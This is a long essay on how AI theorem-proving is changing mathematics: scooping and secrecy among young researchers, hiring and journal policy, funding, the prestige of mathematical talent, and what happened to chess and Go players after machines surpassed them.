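As an example of how this affects a beginner, Chu describes working in August on a project that combined a technique from one paper with an observation from the classical theory. Someone else who heard the plan would have needed three to six months and about 70 pages to carry it out, and colleagues would have thought it very bad manners to take a student's project that way. Chu estimates that a leading model could now write up the same result for about $200.

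On October 29, three doctoral students at MIT published a survey of 268 graduate students and postdocs from about 60 institutions, most of them American, according to Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career*. Some respondents had stopped publicising work in progress for fear that a colleague would have a model finish it first. One recalled a visitor who learned about a problem the respondent's group was still investigating, and then presented an AI-generated proof of it. These are anecdotes from people who volunteered to answer, so they don't show how often this happens.

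Secrecy harms a beginner more than a professor. A student who doesn't give talks gets no advice and meets few of the people who will later decide about jobs. In a second essay, *The AI dissenter viewpoint*, Tasmin Chu expects people to choose between publishing weaker work quickly and developing a theory alone until they can release a hundred pages at once. Neither is a good plan for someone whose contract ends in two years.

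Companies have made the race worse. From October 30, Caltech hosted a "Mathathon" in which participants would prompt models to solve open problems, using $2 million in credits from Anthropic and OpenAI. *Open Letter about the Mathathon* (2026) objects that mathematicians normally take care not to overtake colleagues who are close to finishing a proof, while a stream of AI announcements damages the careers of people who are proving the same results.

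An AI proof can also lead mathematicians to write new papers. According to The Washington Post's *This may be the first academic profession to see its work taken*, OpenAI's construction of a non-sofic group connected papers that Gábor Kun and Andreas Thom had published in 2016 and 2019, and the two quickly wrote another that simplified the construction and built on it. Thom thought the useful new concepts had emerged while people were engaging with the proof. But Kun and Thom were already the experts on that question, and a second-year student would have found it much harder to write a follow-up paper as quickly.

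Faster writing also means more papers to read, and Loh thinks the volume threatens to overwhelm her field. Chu would limit how many papers each person may produce in a year, to encourage better work and stop people flooding arXiv, the server where mathematicians post papers before journal publication. Such a cap could help a beginner who has one careful paper, because rivals could no longer draw attention away from it with twenty quick ones.

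### What editors judge and what committees need

Whether it matters how much of a student's good paper a model wrote depends on who is asking, as Matthew Baker explains in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*. Baker, who teaches at the Georgia Institute of Technology and sits on several editorial boards, wrote the essay in September 2026, just after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result. The boards had been arguing about AI for months, and he saw a consensus forming that editors should judge the quality of the mathematics and not how much of it AI produced.

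Baker agrees with that policy. A reader can use a correct and interesting theorem whoever found it, and editors have no reliable way of discovering how an author arrived at a proof. But hiring, tenure and prize committees rarely have time to master a candidate's papers, so they have relied heavily on which journals accepted them. They take a prestigious journal as a sign that the paper is good, and a good paper as a sign that its author is a good mathematician. The first inference still holds under the new policy, but the second may not. Baker asks, "If journals do not distinguish between human and AI contributions, who will?"

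Students may also lose the comments of human referees, whose reports are often the first detailed response a young author gets from a stranger. Loh says that in the recent round of reviewing for NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, models wrote the criticisms and other models wrote the authors' replies. If that became normal in mathematics, a student could publish several papers without learning what any other person thought of them.

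Loh proposes a journal that would consider a paper only if enough experts in an area had worked on it together and agreed that it contained something new and important. Researchers from another area would review it lightly. In the meantime, people would post individual ideas publicly and invite others to develop them, as the Polymath collaboration did with gaps between primes. Newcomers would attract attention by posting their work, and senior people who worked with them could write well-informed letters of recommendation. She thinks this would remove speed and competition from research.

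Loh's journal would also make newcomers depend heavily on the established members of their area, who would decide whose ideas to take up. David Bessis concedes that judging mathematicians by their theorems gave some protection to people without connections, and the journal would need another way to protect them. Loh offers the model as a starting point and asks for improvements.

### The hiring committee

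Etingof and Gerovitch answer Baker's question by telling committees to stop relying on papers. They think a theorem proved with a great deal of AI help should count as much as one proved without any, and that committees "should assess mathematicians, not the provenance of their theorems". They would look for broad and deep knowledge, judgment, independent vision and the ability to explain. They think the way to find these qualities is to talk to the candidate, so they want hiring to depend far more on lectures, interviews and long conversations, with letters only from people who know the candidate well.

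Someone who has published a proof they don't understand will have trouble answering questions about it for an hour, so talking to applicants about their proofs would restore much of the information that papers no longer provide. But if 300 people apply for a post and three members of the committee each talk to every applicant for an hour, that takes 900 hours, or about half a year of one person's work, before anyone has read a paper. In practice a committee would talk to perhaps a dozen applicants, and it would still have to choose them somehow, most obviously by their papers or the fame of their supervisors. Conversation also favours people who are quick and confident in the committee's language, and it leaves no record that a dean or a rejected applicant could examine.

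Max Weinreich wants departments to reserve some posts for mathematicians who avoid AI and to give AI-free papers more weight in tenure decisions. Chu endorses his plan but concedes that people can lie about whether they used AI. Departments that adopted it would therefore also need interviews, or they would reward dishonest candidates over honest ones.

Baker expects good teaching and exposition to count for more, and thinks research ability alone won't be enough to get a job. Tao and Gowers both call for more credit for explaining and refereeing, so senior mathematicians agree a fair amount about what to reward. Very little of this has become policy. Loh asked around in the summer and found few plans at journals and statistical societies. At a workshop in the Black Forest in late July, nearly everyone used AI often and most called themselves optimists, but nobody had a plan, and people said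 that "someone higher up" should act. Loh pointed out that some of the most influential people in the field were in the room. No mathematics department appears to have announced that it will hire by oral examination or accept a thesis without a new proof.

### Who pays for the posts

A student who impresses a committee still needs a funded job. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent President Trump a plan for American research, *Science: A New Golden Age*. In it, Kratsios (2026) wrote that the country had become too dependent on "a narrow set of legacy institutions". He wants federal agencies to put individual scientists ahead of those institutions and to fund new kinds of research organisation as well as universities.

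Kratsios uses mathematics to show what combining AI with automatic checking can do. In early 2024 a group set out to formalize the prime number theorem, which describes how primes thin out among large numbers. After eighteen months, more than twenty people had made progress but were stuck on the complex analysis. In September 2025 a start-up used AI to finish the formalization in three weeks, with 1,100 formally verified theorems and definitions. Kratsios concludes that mathematicians used to collaborate in small networks that depended on reputation and proximity, and that formal verification now lets strangers work together without having to trust each other. He also repeats a suggestion that future mathematicians may design industrialized systems instead of working alone as artisans.

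Michael Harris and Rodrigo Ochigame pointed Understanding AI's reporter to this document as an example of rhetoric that could lead to cuts in mathematics funding. The text only partly supports their concern. Kratsios bases his case against the older institutions on paperwork, slow grants and cautious review panels, and makes it long before he discusses mathematics. He never proposes taking money from mathematics departments, and his plan to expand graduate fellowships that students can take from one university to another could help a beginner. But he also says verification has replaced small, trusting networks, and a mathematics department is more or less one of those. An official looking for savings could easily combine that claim with his case against the older institutions to justify cuts.

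In the budget advice that came with the plan, however, Kratsios and Russell Vought, the White House budget director, listed mathematics and computer sciences among the fields that agencies should prioritise in the 2028 fiscal year, Eos reports. This is a recommendation, and Congress decides what to spend. Recent experience suggests that such money may favour mathematics connected with AI. When the US National Science Foundation opened the new institute for computer-aided reasoning in autumn 2025, the budgets of all its sister institutes were being cut, according to Avigad.

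Many mathematicians reply that proving theorems was never the main reason the public paid them. Baker says it is no secret that most universities employ so many mathematicians because so many undergraduates take mathematics courses. Chu adds that the public benefits when mathematicians teach calculus to future engineers and train graduate students who then go into industry, and that it would lose those benefits if models replaced them, even if the models proved theorems more cheaply. Etingof and Gerovitch expect more work in applying mathematics, particularly to AI safety. They also note that universities generally can't use the endowments for some posts for anything else, and that students kept coming to lectures long after excellent textbooks and recordings were available online.

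The argument that teaching protects mathematicians' jobs is strong for the near future, because universities change slowly, but it is weaker as a defence of research. If teaching pays for the post, a university could keep the mathematician and take away the research time. And if AI tutors turn out to teach first-year calculus well enough, universities would also lose their main reason for having large mathematics departments. *What Happens to Mathematicians When AI Can Do the Math?*, from Washington University in St. Louis, forecasts that the case for funding a significant fraction of today's posts will weaken substantially over the next fifteen years, for roughly this reason. Nobody knows yet how well AI will teach, and earlier predictions that technology would empty lecture halls were wrong.

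Ken Ono, a number theorist who heads a committee planning for the future of mathematics with AI, told Loh that he expects theoretical research to shrink to a small fraction of its present size within three to five years. The remaining academics would work more like humanities scholars, explaining the beauty and truth of arguments. He thinks the best way to train current doctoral students is to encourage them to explore other fields and careers outside universities. Loh found this hard to accept, since many of her students love the problem-solving itself. Chu raises a similar objection, asking whether reading AI-generated mathematics full-time "sound[s] like a profession or a hobby".

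### AI or the budget?

In March 2026 a doctoral student about to graduate told other beginners not to worry too much, but warned that this advice might be out of date for later readers (seewoo5, 2026, *Early-stage mathematicians in the age of AI*). By late October most respondents to the MIT students' survey were worried. About 70% thought they were less likely to stay in academia than they had been a few months earlier, and 76% expected AI to make tenure-track jobs harder to get, while 7% expected it to make them easier to get. Although 81% had considered changing their plans because of AI, only 8% had decided to.

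Worried people are more likely to fill in a survey about AI, and the MIT students say their sample isn't representative. But their results fit what Álvaro Lozano-Robledo, a professor at the University of Connecticut, wrote in Proofs and Prompts' *A Response to “Who will become the new mathematicians of Math 2.0?”* (2026). He was replying to an anonymous doctoral student's post, which he urged colleagues with secure jobs to read because many students think the same way.

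Some of this pessimism may not come from AI. *Before the Exodus?* surveyed 916 young biomedical scientists in the United States soon after the government began changing its science funding in early 2025. Barely half said they were likely to stay in academia, 22 percentage points fewer than had felt that way six months earlier. AI could do little research at the time, so money and politics can evidently cause a large drop on their own. The two surveys aren't directly comparable, because this one measures the fall in the share of people likely to stay, while the other counts everyone who had become any less likely to stay.

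Young American mathematicians have faced both problems at once. The cuts to research institutes that Avigad describes were under way about a year before OpenAI's October release. Births in the United States have also mostly fallen since 2007, so universities can expect fewer 18-year-olds, and therefore fewer calculus students, regardless of AI. If a department advertises fewer posts next year, any of these could be the reason.

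Counts of jobs and applications could eventually help separate them, especially if countries that didn't cut research budgets show the same decline. The first full hiring season since the October release is still under way, and departments probably settled most of this autumn's vacancies before the release. Doctoral applicants are only now deciding whether to apply. Useful figures on hiring or doctoral applications won't exist until well into 2027.

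## Mathematical ability as a sign of intelligence

People treat mathematical ability as a sign of general intelligence, partly because nearly everyone has sat a mathematics exam and noticed who did well, and partly because of much older ideas about what mathematics is. This prestige differs from a mathematician's standing among colleagues because it extends to a ten-year-old who is quick at fractions as well as to a Fields medallist. It also explains why AI companies advertise theorems to people who can't read the proofs.

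### How mathematics acquired its prestige

Greek philosophers in the traditions of Pythagoras and Plato thought that number and proportion were part of the structure of reality, and so placed mathematics above any practical craft. *On the past and future of math* (Wu, 2026) traces the reputation of mathematics from these philosophers to the present. Yates retells a story that shows the same attitude. When a student asked Euclid what he would gain from the lessons, Euclid told a servant to give the student three coins, since he evidently needed to profit from whatever he learned, and then threw him out.

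Medieval universities taught arithmetic, geometry, astronomy and music together as the quadrivium, so for centuries an educated person was someone who had studied them. Augustine had already given mathematical objects a place in Christian philosophy, and early modern thinkers often believed that God had ordered the world and that people could read it through mathematics. Galileo described nature as a book, and Newton's *Principia* used mathematics to predict how bodies move. Governments and armies also came to need people who could navigate, survey land and aim artillery.

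Wu thinks mass schooling may matter more than any of this. Schools use mathematics, and algebra in particular, to decide who enters advanced classes and who can apply for the best universities and careers. Pupils learn that mathematics is useful, but also that it determines who counts as clever. Most people can form some opinion of a poem but not of a paper in algebraic geometry, and Wu suggests that this makes mathematical research seem mysterious to them.

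Wu's essay is personal and offers no way to compare Plato's influence with that of algebra exams. Still, schooling is the most convincing explanation for what people believe today, since someone who gave up on algebra at fourteen has probably never heard of the quadrivium.

According to Wu, mathematics earned its reputation from a few basic concepts that turned out to be enormously useful. Apollonius studied the ellipse in about the third century BCE, and Kepler used it in 1609 to describe the orbit of Mars. George Boole published the rules of his algebra of logic in 1847, and Claude Shannon based the theory of digital circuits on them in 1938. People extend their admiration for such concepts to all current research, although Wu expects most of it never to have a use outside mathematics. If Wu is right, the public's respect has never depended much on what researchers were doing, and AI could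 take over much of their research before most people changed their view of mathematics.

Employers once valued people who could calculate quickly by hand, but machines have already taken over that mathematical skill. The economics writer Noah Smith, in Noahpinion's *The end of the age of heroes*, remembers racing a great-uncle who could multiply large numbers in his head and usually beat Smith's calculator. Smith says such people are now just a curiosity. Mathematics as a whole kept its prestige, perhaps because mathematicians moved on to harder things, as Ellenberg described.

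### Which fields people think need brilliance

In January 2015 Sarah-Jane Leslie, Andrei Cimpian and colleagues published a study in *Science* that measured this kind of belief. They asked more than 1,800 professors, postdocs and graduate students in 30 fields at American research universities how far they agreed with four statements about their own field. One was that being a top scholar in it requires "a special aptitude that just can't be taught". Another, scored in reverse, was that anyone can become a top scholar with enough effort and dedication. The average gave each field a score for how much its members believe in raw talent. Fields with higher scores tended to award a smaller share of their doctorates to women, which the researchers attributed to people associating brilliance with men.

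Meyer, Cimpian and Leslie (2015), in *Women are underrepresented in fields where success is believed to require brilliance*, put the same statements to two online samples of the American public, of 307 and 302 people. The correlation between a field's score and its share of women was −0.59 in one sample and −0.63 in the other, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. These beliefs can statistically account for about 35% to 40% of the variation in women's share between fields. That share does not simply follow the divide between the sciences and the humanities. In 2011 women earned 28.6% of American doctorates in mathematics, 31.4% in philosophy and 72.1% in psychology.

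Participants also tended to imagine that people in brilliance-based fields work alone and compete with one another. In Philadelphia, Akshay Venkatesh complained about a similar image of mathematics. The finding suggests that admiration for genius may be hard to separate from the impression that a field is a contest.

The economists Ginther and Kahn thought the study had mistaken an effect of mathematics for an effect of beliefs about brilliance. In *Comment on “Expectations of brilliance underlie gender distributions across academic disciplines”*, they matched 28 of the fields with scores on the Graduate Record Examination, which American graduate schools use in admissions. The share of women in a field correlated at −0.79 with its average quantitative score, but only at −0.58 with its beliefs about talent. When they added the quantitative score, the verbal score and the ratio of the two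 to the original analysis, the apparent effect of the beliefs shrank by two-thirds and was no longer statistically significant.

In *Response to Comment on “Expectations of brilliance underlie gender distributions”*, Cimpian and Leslie objected to Ginther and Kahn's use of the ratio of quantitative to verbal scores. An analysis of this kind estimates the effect of changing one quantity while the others stay the same, but the ratio can't change if both scores stay the same. The calculation therefore gives implausible results. One of them implies that a moderate rise in the ratio would lower a field's share of women by about 280 percentage points, more than 17 times the gap between history and mathematics, which is about 16 points. In 22 analyses that avoided the worst of this problem, beliefs about talent still predicted the share of women.

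Ginther and Kahn had also tried leaving the ratio out, and the effect of beliefs was still not significant. But their estimate of −0.32 was close to the −0.38 that Cimpian and Leslie got from a similar analysis and counted as significant. The two teams weighted the fields differently, and with only 28 fields, a choice like that can determine whether a result is significant.

Later research has supported parts of the theory and undermined others. Hannak, Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *Field-Specific Ability Beliefs as an Explanation for Gender Differences*, followed the career records of more than 86,000 academics. Women were less likely than men to enter fields that prize brilliance and more likely to leave them. The study took its scores for each field from the 2015 survey, so it did not measure beliefs again. Li and Bates (2025), in *Boys are smart (and really dull and pretty average)*,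 tried to reproduce the stereotype linking brilliance with men, but in two direct replications, ten-year-old boys and girls each picked their own sex as the smartest.

Both sides of the argument about women accept the link between mathematics and talent. Ginther and Kahn say that people in mathematical fields are more likely to believe that ability is innate, and Cimpian and Leslie say that academics and everyone else think success in mathematics depends largely on raw ability. The belief may be partly right. *Beliefs in “Brilliance” and Belonging Uncertainty in Male and Female STEM Students* cites earlier work at the same university, which found that general intelligence explained differences in mathematics exam results better among physics and mathematics students than among mechanical engineering students. But the researchers couldn't say how far beliefs about a field reflect what it demands,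 and being good at exams isn't the same as being good at research.

The 2015 survey took place long before AI systems were proving theorems that specialists had failed to prove. These systems get their ability from training, so engineers have now taught a machine something that many people thought could not be taught. Psychologists could easily put the same four statements to the public again to see whether people's views of mathematics have changed relative to their views of, say, philosophy.

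### What people do when a machine catches up

The psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin became interested in this when a program was beating the world's best players at Go. They noticed that people often sounded defensive about it, and that the conversation drifted towards what AI still couldn't do. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) describes the experiments that followed.

Santoro and Monin listed twenty human attributes. They thought people share ten of these with AI, including doing computations, using logic and remembering things. They thought the other ten were distinctive of people, including having a sense of humour, being moral and feeling love. A preliminary survey of 200 people supported this division. About 800 others then read an article, either about the AI revolution or about the remarkable attributes of trees, and rated how essential each attribute is to being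 human.

People who had read about AI rated the distinctive attributes as more essential than people who had read about trees did. In another experiment, telling people that AI was improving had the same effect. The researchers had also expected people who read about AI to rate the attributes shared with AI, such as logic, as less essential, but they didn't. The four experiments had nearly 5,000 participants in total, according to Santoro and Monin's summary for SPSP, a society of social psychologists.

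This is mildly reassuring for mathematicians, since computation and logic are the closest things on the list to what they do. But if the ratings for humour and love rise while the rating for logic stays the same, logic still falls relative to them. The ratings also measure how essential a trait is to being human, which is different from how much people admire it. Most of us would say that having desires is essential to being human, but we don't admire people for having them.

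The experiments also tested a less threatening situation than the present one. In the preliminary survey, people rated humans as more capable than AI on all twenty attributes, even computation, although the gap was small for the shared ones. They were thinking of AI that was catching up with humans, not AI that had surpassed everyone. Santoro and Monin collected their data before ChatGPT became widely known, and they wonder whether people who use such tools every day still feel threatened.

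*Creative destruction* (Conlon and Schwardmann, October 2026) reports three studies of how people value work once a machine can do it. The 1,025 participants designed computer games with an AI coding agent and also bought games. Games that an AI designed on its own did better than those of the human producers, who included professional creatives and had not expected this. Buyers were not willing to pay more for a game when told that a person had designed it.

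In *When AI Does the Work*, Milanova and Wang (2026) showed more than 3,600 people in the United States and the Netherlands identical slogans for public health campaigns, attributed to either an AI system or a human professional. Those who thought AI had written the slogans found less meaning in evaluating them. So the label mattered to the people doing the work, whereas the buyers in the other study didn't care enough to pay for it. Kirwin Hampshire, quoted by Noahpinion, expects something similar in mathematics, where he thinks prompting a model for proofs will be "as auraless as ordering doordash".

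A less obvious danger is that AI may lead people to think less of one another. *AI-induced dehumanization* reports that when machines show social and emotional abilities, people see a humanlike mind in them and then judge real people to be less human. The effect was weaker when the machines had abilities that people couldn't have, because participants then saw a contrast. A system that writes 17 million lines of proof might well be such a machine. If so, theorem proving would do less damage to people's view of each other than a friendly chatbot would, but this is a guess, because none of the experiments covered mathematics or mathematicians.

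### Could mathematical talent lose its esteem?

People who expect mathematical talent to lose esteem often begin with what schools have taught people to admire. Bhattacharya, in *AI is revolutionising mathematics*, writes that generations of children have learned to see mathematics as pushing symbols around until the right answer comes out, while mathematicians talk about patterns, symmetry and surprise. He quotes David Bessis, who says that mathematicians "sold a bogus idea of math to billions of people" and calls the consequence perhaps the largest product recall in memory. If people admired mathematicians for getting right answers, they have less reason to when a phone can get them too.

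Bhattacharya wants people to value the years of apprenticeship and struggle behind a result. He may well be right that they should, but his essay has no evidence that they will, and the game buyers in Conlon and Schwardmann's studies weren't interested in paying extra for a human designer. That finding may not carry over to mathematics, since people mainly buy games to play them, and they can be pleased that a human proved a theorem without spending anything.

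Monin thinks the AI Effect, as he and Santoro call it, could eventually change how much different jobs pay. When Simmons asked whether lawyers and quants (people who do mathematics for financial firms) might earn less, and teachers and carers more, he said this was certainly possible. His data support only the second change, because participants valued warmth and morality more but didn't value logic any less.

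Wu argues instead that if outsiders respect mathematics because they can't see into it, a tool that lets them take part should reduce the mystery. Wu hopes that mathematics will become less like a closed priesthood, with engineers and members of the public supplying problems from their own lives. Liam Price, a 23-year-old amateur with no advanced training, solved an Erdős problem with ChatGPT in April, but specialists still had to explain what was new about the argument, and most people could not have followed it. Wu also expects the change to be slow, because journals, hiring committees and reputations tend to outlast the conditions that produced them.

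Schools may be slower to stop treating mathematical ability as a sign of intelligence. Mathematicians can now present a proof that a model found, but pupils can't do that in a supervised exam. Exams also compare pupils with one another, not with machines, and they still distinguished between pupils after calculators arrived. As long as the results predict something that universities and employers want to know, mathematics can remain a sign of intelligence for sixteen-year-olds after it has stopped being one for professors. Oddly, schoolwork would then be better evidence of a person's intelligence than original research. But if fewer jobs need algebra, schools might test it less, and mathematics would become a weaker sign of intelligence.

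### Moving intelligence somewhere else

The meaning of "intelligence" could also change, so that proving theorems stops being the best example of it. Sergiu Klainerman calls mathematics "the highest expression of human rationality", but he doesn't think AI's success at it makes machines more intelligent than people. He gives the example of AlphaZero, which plays chess and Go far better than its designers, though hardly anyone would call it more intelligent than they are.

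His answer is that the usual measures of intelligence leave out some of the most important abilities. IQ tests don't capture how well someone chooses worthwhile goals, keeps working towards them, and judges when to change direction or give up. People can also notice when the way a problem is framed limits them, question its assumptions, and invent concepts that get past those limits. He adds that living in a body shapes human thought through hunger, pain, fear and desire, and that cameras and mechanical limbs don't give a machine that experience. He also includes taste, faith, empathy and competitiveness, because they influence which questions people care about.

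Klainerman's strongest argument is about goals. He accepts that AI can change course when an attempt at a proof fails, but it does so in pursuit of a conjecture that somebody else selected. In 2026 people chose nearly all the problems that AI systems became famous for solving. That could change, but researchers could at least test his claim.

His point about the body is harder to use. Pain and desire may shape human thought, but mathematicians have no more of them than nurses or bricklayers do. If bodily experience became central to what people mean by intelligence, the word would no longer single out mathematicians, whose subject owed much of its reputation to seeming independent of the body. Klainerman's view also depends on his belief that reality extends beyond the physical world and that the mind explores this larger reality, with mathematics as the clearest example. Readers who think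 the mind is what the brain does will find this part less persuasive.

A sceptic would say that he is moving the goalposts. Deni Ellis Béchard makes this complaint more generally in Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, where a friend tells him that most people in 1995 would have called today's AI humanlike or better in intelligence if they could have tried it. According to Semafor's *AI keeps pushing intelligence boundaries* (2025), Béchard noted that it barely made the news when GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test by convincing people that it was human.

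*Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) warns against defining real understanding so that AI can never have it. People are also unreliable, uneven in their abilities and sometimes right by luck or rote memory, yet we judge machines much more harshly for the same failings. The essay raises the uncomfortable possibility that some of the abilities people are proudest of are not much more sophisticated than the algorithms that imitate them. It also criticizes the idea that AI will soon make every human contribution pointless, and looks for a position between these two views.

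In partial defence of Klainerman, people were saying that IQ tests miss judgment and persistence long before a computer proved anything, so he didn't invent these criteria to keep machines out. But the weight he puts on them is new. Santoro and Monin's results suggest that many people would accept this shift, since participants in their experiments also gave more weight to attributes that AI seemed to lack. However, these were attributes such as personality and relationships, and the researchers asked about being human, not about being intelligent. People might value love more than intelligence and still think that intelligence means being good at mathematics.

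Klainerman also says that earlier technologies mostly disrupted the jobs of people with less formal education, while academics explained why those people had to adapt. He suspects that some of the present alarm comes from academics now being the ones who have to adapt.

### The end of heroes

Noah Smith wrote his essay in August, the week OpenAI published its first ten results. He thinks mathematicians will keep their jobs and much of their prestige and will lose only heroism, by which he means knowing that their rare abilities were indispensable.

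Smith explains heroism as a product of how societies store knowledge. A society knows far more than any one person, but it passes ideas on by teaching and conversation, so each idea has to fit in one person's head. Smith concludes that one person also had to come up with each idea, so everyone else depended on the few who could conceive ideas at the limit of what a person can hold. He thinks mathematicians such as Newton, Wiles and Perelman were perhaps the clearest examples. AI can absorb and combine knowledge without fitting it into anyone's head, so it doesn't need such people.

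Smith's step from understanding to discovery doesn't quite follow. A group can develop an idea that none of its members would have found alone, and each of them can understand it afterwards. Smith partly concedes this in a footnote, saying that people can break a complicated idea into pieces. About a hundred authors wrote the classification of finite simple groups. Even his best example, Newton's calculus, is doubtful, since Leibniz invented calculus independently. The public's picture of the lone genius was already somewhat simplified before AI, so its disappearance may change mathematics less than it changes the stories people tell about the field.

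Tao described the same change a month before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, in "No More Heroes", an interview with the YouTube channel Numberphile. McBurnett quotes him as saying that mathematics is moving into "an industrial era" of much larger projects. Tao saw something romantic in the heroic age, with its image of Andrew Wiles working in an attic for seven years, and said that exciting things were becoming possible while others were being lost. McBurnett points out that physics and biology made this change generations ago and now have experiments with thousands of authors.

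The history of physics is encouraging for mathematicians who worry about prestige. Hannak and colleagues name physics, alongside philosophy, as a field whose members tend to believe that success depends on brilliance, and the survey behind that finding dates from decades after physicists started working in enormous teams. Working in large teams evidently didn't stop people from thinking that physicists are exceptionally clever. But those teams were made up of people, and nobody has yet seen a field keep that reputation while machines do the hardest part of its work.

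Smith expects mathematicians to stay prestigious because most people will still be unable to do what they do. A teenager may be able to get a proof of a famous conjecture by pressing a button, but won't understand it. This argument relies on the opacity of mathematics to outsiders, which Wu expects AI to weaken. For now Smith seems closer to the truth, because having a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on your laptop would do little to help you follow it. But the public rarely hears about the people who explain theorems, and it isn't clear that understanding a machine's proof will impress outsiders as much as being the first to find a proof did.

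Smith expects mathematics without AI to become a hobby or a sport for people who simply like proving things, just as people still sprint although cars are faster and still make furniture by hand.

One of Smith's readers thought he was too relaxed about this. The reader described his father, an ordinary employee whom strangers once approached on a nature reserve because he was the local authority on birdsong and plumage. Phones can now identify birds. The reader thinks people need status as they need love and security, and get it by becoming known for being good at something. Technology has long been removing these small reputations, such as those for navigating by memory or diagnosing an engine by its sound. Smith tells mathematicians to find meaning as regular people, but he overlooks how many regular people have lost a reputation of this kind.

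The comparison with sport has a further problem. Anyone watching a race can see who wins and that the runners aren't in cars. Hardly anyone can follow a research proof, and no reader can be sure that its author didn't use a model. To admire a proof as a personal feat, people would need to know that someone produced it alone, which would require timed supervision. The International Mathematical Olympiad already provides this, though its problems take hours, while research problems can take years. If the public goes on admiring mathematical talent mainly as a feat, it may come to admire school contestants most, and mathematics will look even more like a competition, which is how Venkatesh wishes people would stop seeing it.

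## What happened to chess and Go players after machines beat them

Noah Smith predicts that people will keep proving theorems for sport. Chess and Go offer a test of this, because machines overtook the best human players in 1997 and 2016, respectively.

### Chess after Deep Blue

In May 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½. People kept playing chess, and Chess.com, the largest chess website, passed 100 million registered accounts in December 2022, though many are surely idle. People also watched more chess, with 41.2 million hours viewed on the streaming site Twitch between March and August 2020, about four times as much as in the previous six months, The New York Times reported that autumn.

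The world chess championship prize fund was $3 million in 1990, when Garry Kasparov played Anatoly Karpov, and $2.5 million in 2024, when Gukesh Dommaraju played Ding Liren. After inflation, the 2024 fund was worth about a third as much. Prize funds are a narrow measure of earnings, since leading players now also make money from online events and streaming.

Dahlgren (2026), in *Blackboards, chessboards and AIs*, hopes that AI will bring mathematics the kind of attention that chess got after Deep Blue. But the boom in online chess came during a pandemic, more than twenty years after Kasparov's defeat, so it's hard to give Deep Blue much of the credit. Chess engines probably helped in a smaller way, by letting broadcasters show a bar with the computer's estimate of who is winning. The bar helps casual viewers follow a game between grandmasters, but nothing similar exists for a lecture in number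 theory.

### Move 37 and Lee Sedol's retirement

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol four games to one.

The most famous moment was AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game, which AlphaGo won. The move was a "shoulder hit", a stone placed diagonally above an opponent's stone to press it towards the edge. Players normally do this on the fourth line from the edge. AlphaGo did it on the fifth, which is usually thought to give the opponent too much territory along the side. The program estimated the chance of a human playing there at about one in ten thousand. Alberto (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, recalls that Go masters described the move as strange, beautiful, a mistake and "not a human move".

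Lee's first reaction was that he had to study more. But he retired in November 2019, telling the news agency Yonhap that even if he became number one, there was an entity he couldn't defeat. He has since given another reason. The forum user towforce (2026), in *Article*, quotes an MIT Technology Review interview in which Lee says he learned Go as an art, but "if you copy your moves from an answer key, that's no longer art".

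Lee isn't bitter about AI, however. Now a professor, he called himself someone who lost his job to AI and said there was no need to panic (연, 2026, *나도 AI로 직업을 잃은 사람...당황할 필요없다*). Two weeks later, he said the difference between himself and Shin Jin-seo, the current world number one, was like that between heaven and earth (장, 2026, *알파고 이후 AI 고도화… 쓸수록 새로운 '인간의 수' 나온다*). He thinks Go has shown that people improve quickly when they understand and learn from AI.

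### How professional play changed

Good evidence supports Lee's claim about improvement. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves that Go professionals played in the first sixty moves of their games between 1950 and 2021. For each position, they had KataGo, a free program much stronger than any person, choose its own move, then compared the two moves by the player's chance of winning afterwards. If KataGo's move would give the player a 55% chance and the player's own move gives 52%, the player's move scores 97 out of 100. The comparison took 58 billion simulated game patterns.

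The quality of professional Go players' moves barely changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory and the release of other very strong programs in 2017.

The researchers also looked for the first move in each game that created a sequence nobody had played before. That move should come later as the record of past games grows, and it did until 2016, when players suddenly began making it earlier. Before the programs arrived, a novel move scored about 0.61 points worse than other moves on average. Afterwards, ordinary moves improved by about 0.60 points and novel ones by about 1.11, so the gap shrank to about 0.09. These gains are small for a single move, but they add up because each player makes thirty of a game's first sixty moves.

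Shin and colleagues tested whether players had got these results by memorising the computer's moves. They threw out every human move that matched KataGo's choice, about 40% of the total, and found that the remaining moves had improved in much the same way. Moves after the twentieth had also improved, although by then nearly every game has reached a position that has never occurred before. Adding 600,000 computer moves to the historical record, as if they had been played just before AlphaGo's victory, hardly changed the rise in novelty.

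This doesn't prove that novelty caused the improvement, and a before-and-after comparison can't rule out the effects of other changes in the same years. In *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023) provide further evidence that AI was responsible. Across 749,190 moves, they found that players made fewer and smaller errors after a strong program became available. The gains were larger among younger players and in countries with more exposure to AI.

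Players seem to have needed more than the machine's answers. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) concludes that people improve when they can observe the program's reasoning. The essayist Henrik Karlsson gives the example of AlphaGo, which showed only its moves, and Leela Zero, a later public program that also showed what it had considered. The Lean code for the Riemann hypothesis is more like AlphaGo's moves, and Rubinstein and others are writing guides to try to explain the reasoning behind it.

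### Uniform openings, uneven incomes

Play has improved, but not everyone is pleased. Go professionals train with KataGo every day, and many say that the first fifty moves of a game often match what AI would suggest, according to Fanatical Futurist's *AI and intelligence* (2026). Ke Jie, the Chinese champion who lost 0–3 to AlphaGo in 2017, said in 2021 that seeing the same openings again and again was "very tiring and painful to watch". According to the same article, one benefit is that more women are rising through the ranks.

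This and the finding of the study of novelty can both be true, because players can all abandon the old openings and end up playing the same new ones. One popular piece of evidence that players copy AI is weak, though. Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* reports that Shin Jin-seo matches AI's choice over 37% of the time. In the data of Shin and colleagues, about 40% of moves matched KataGo's, and 66 of the 71 years covered came before AlphaGo. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, but strong players evidently agreed with the machine quite often before they could consult it.

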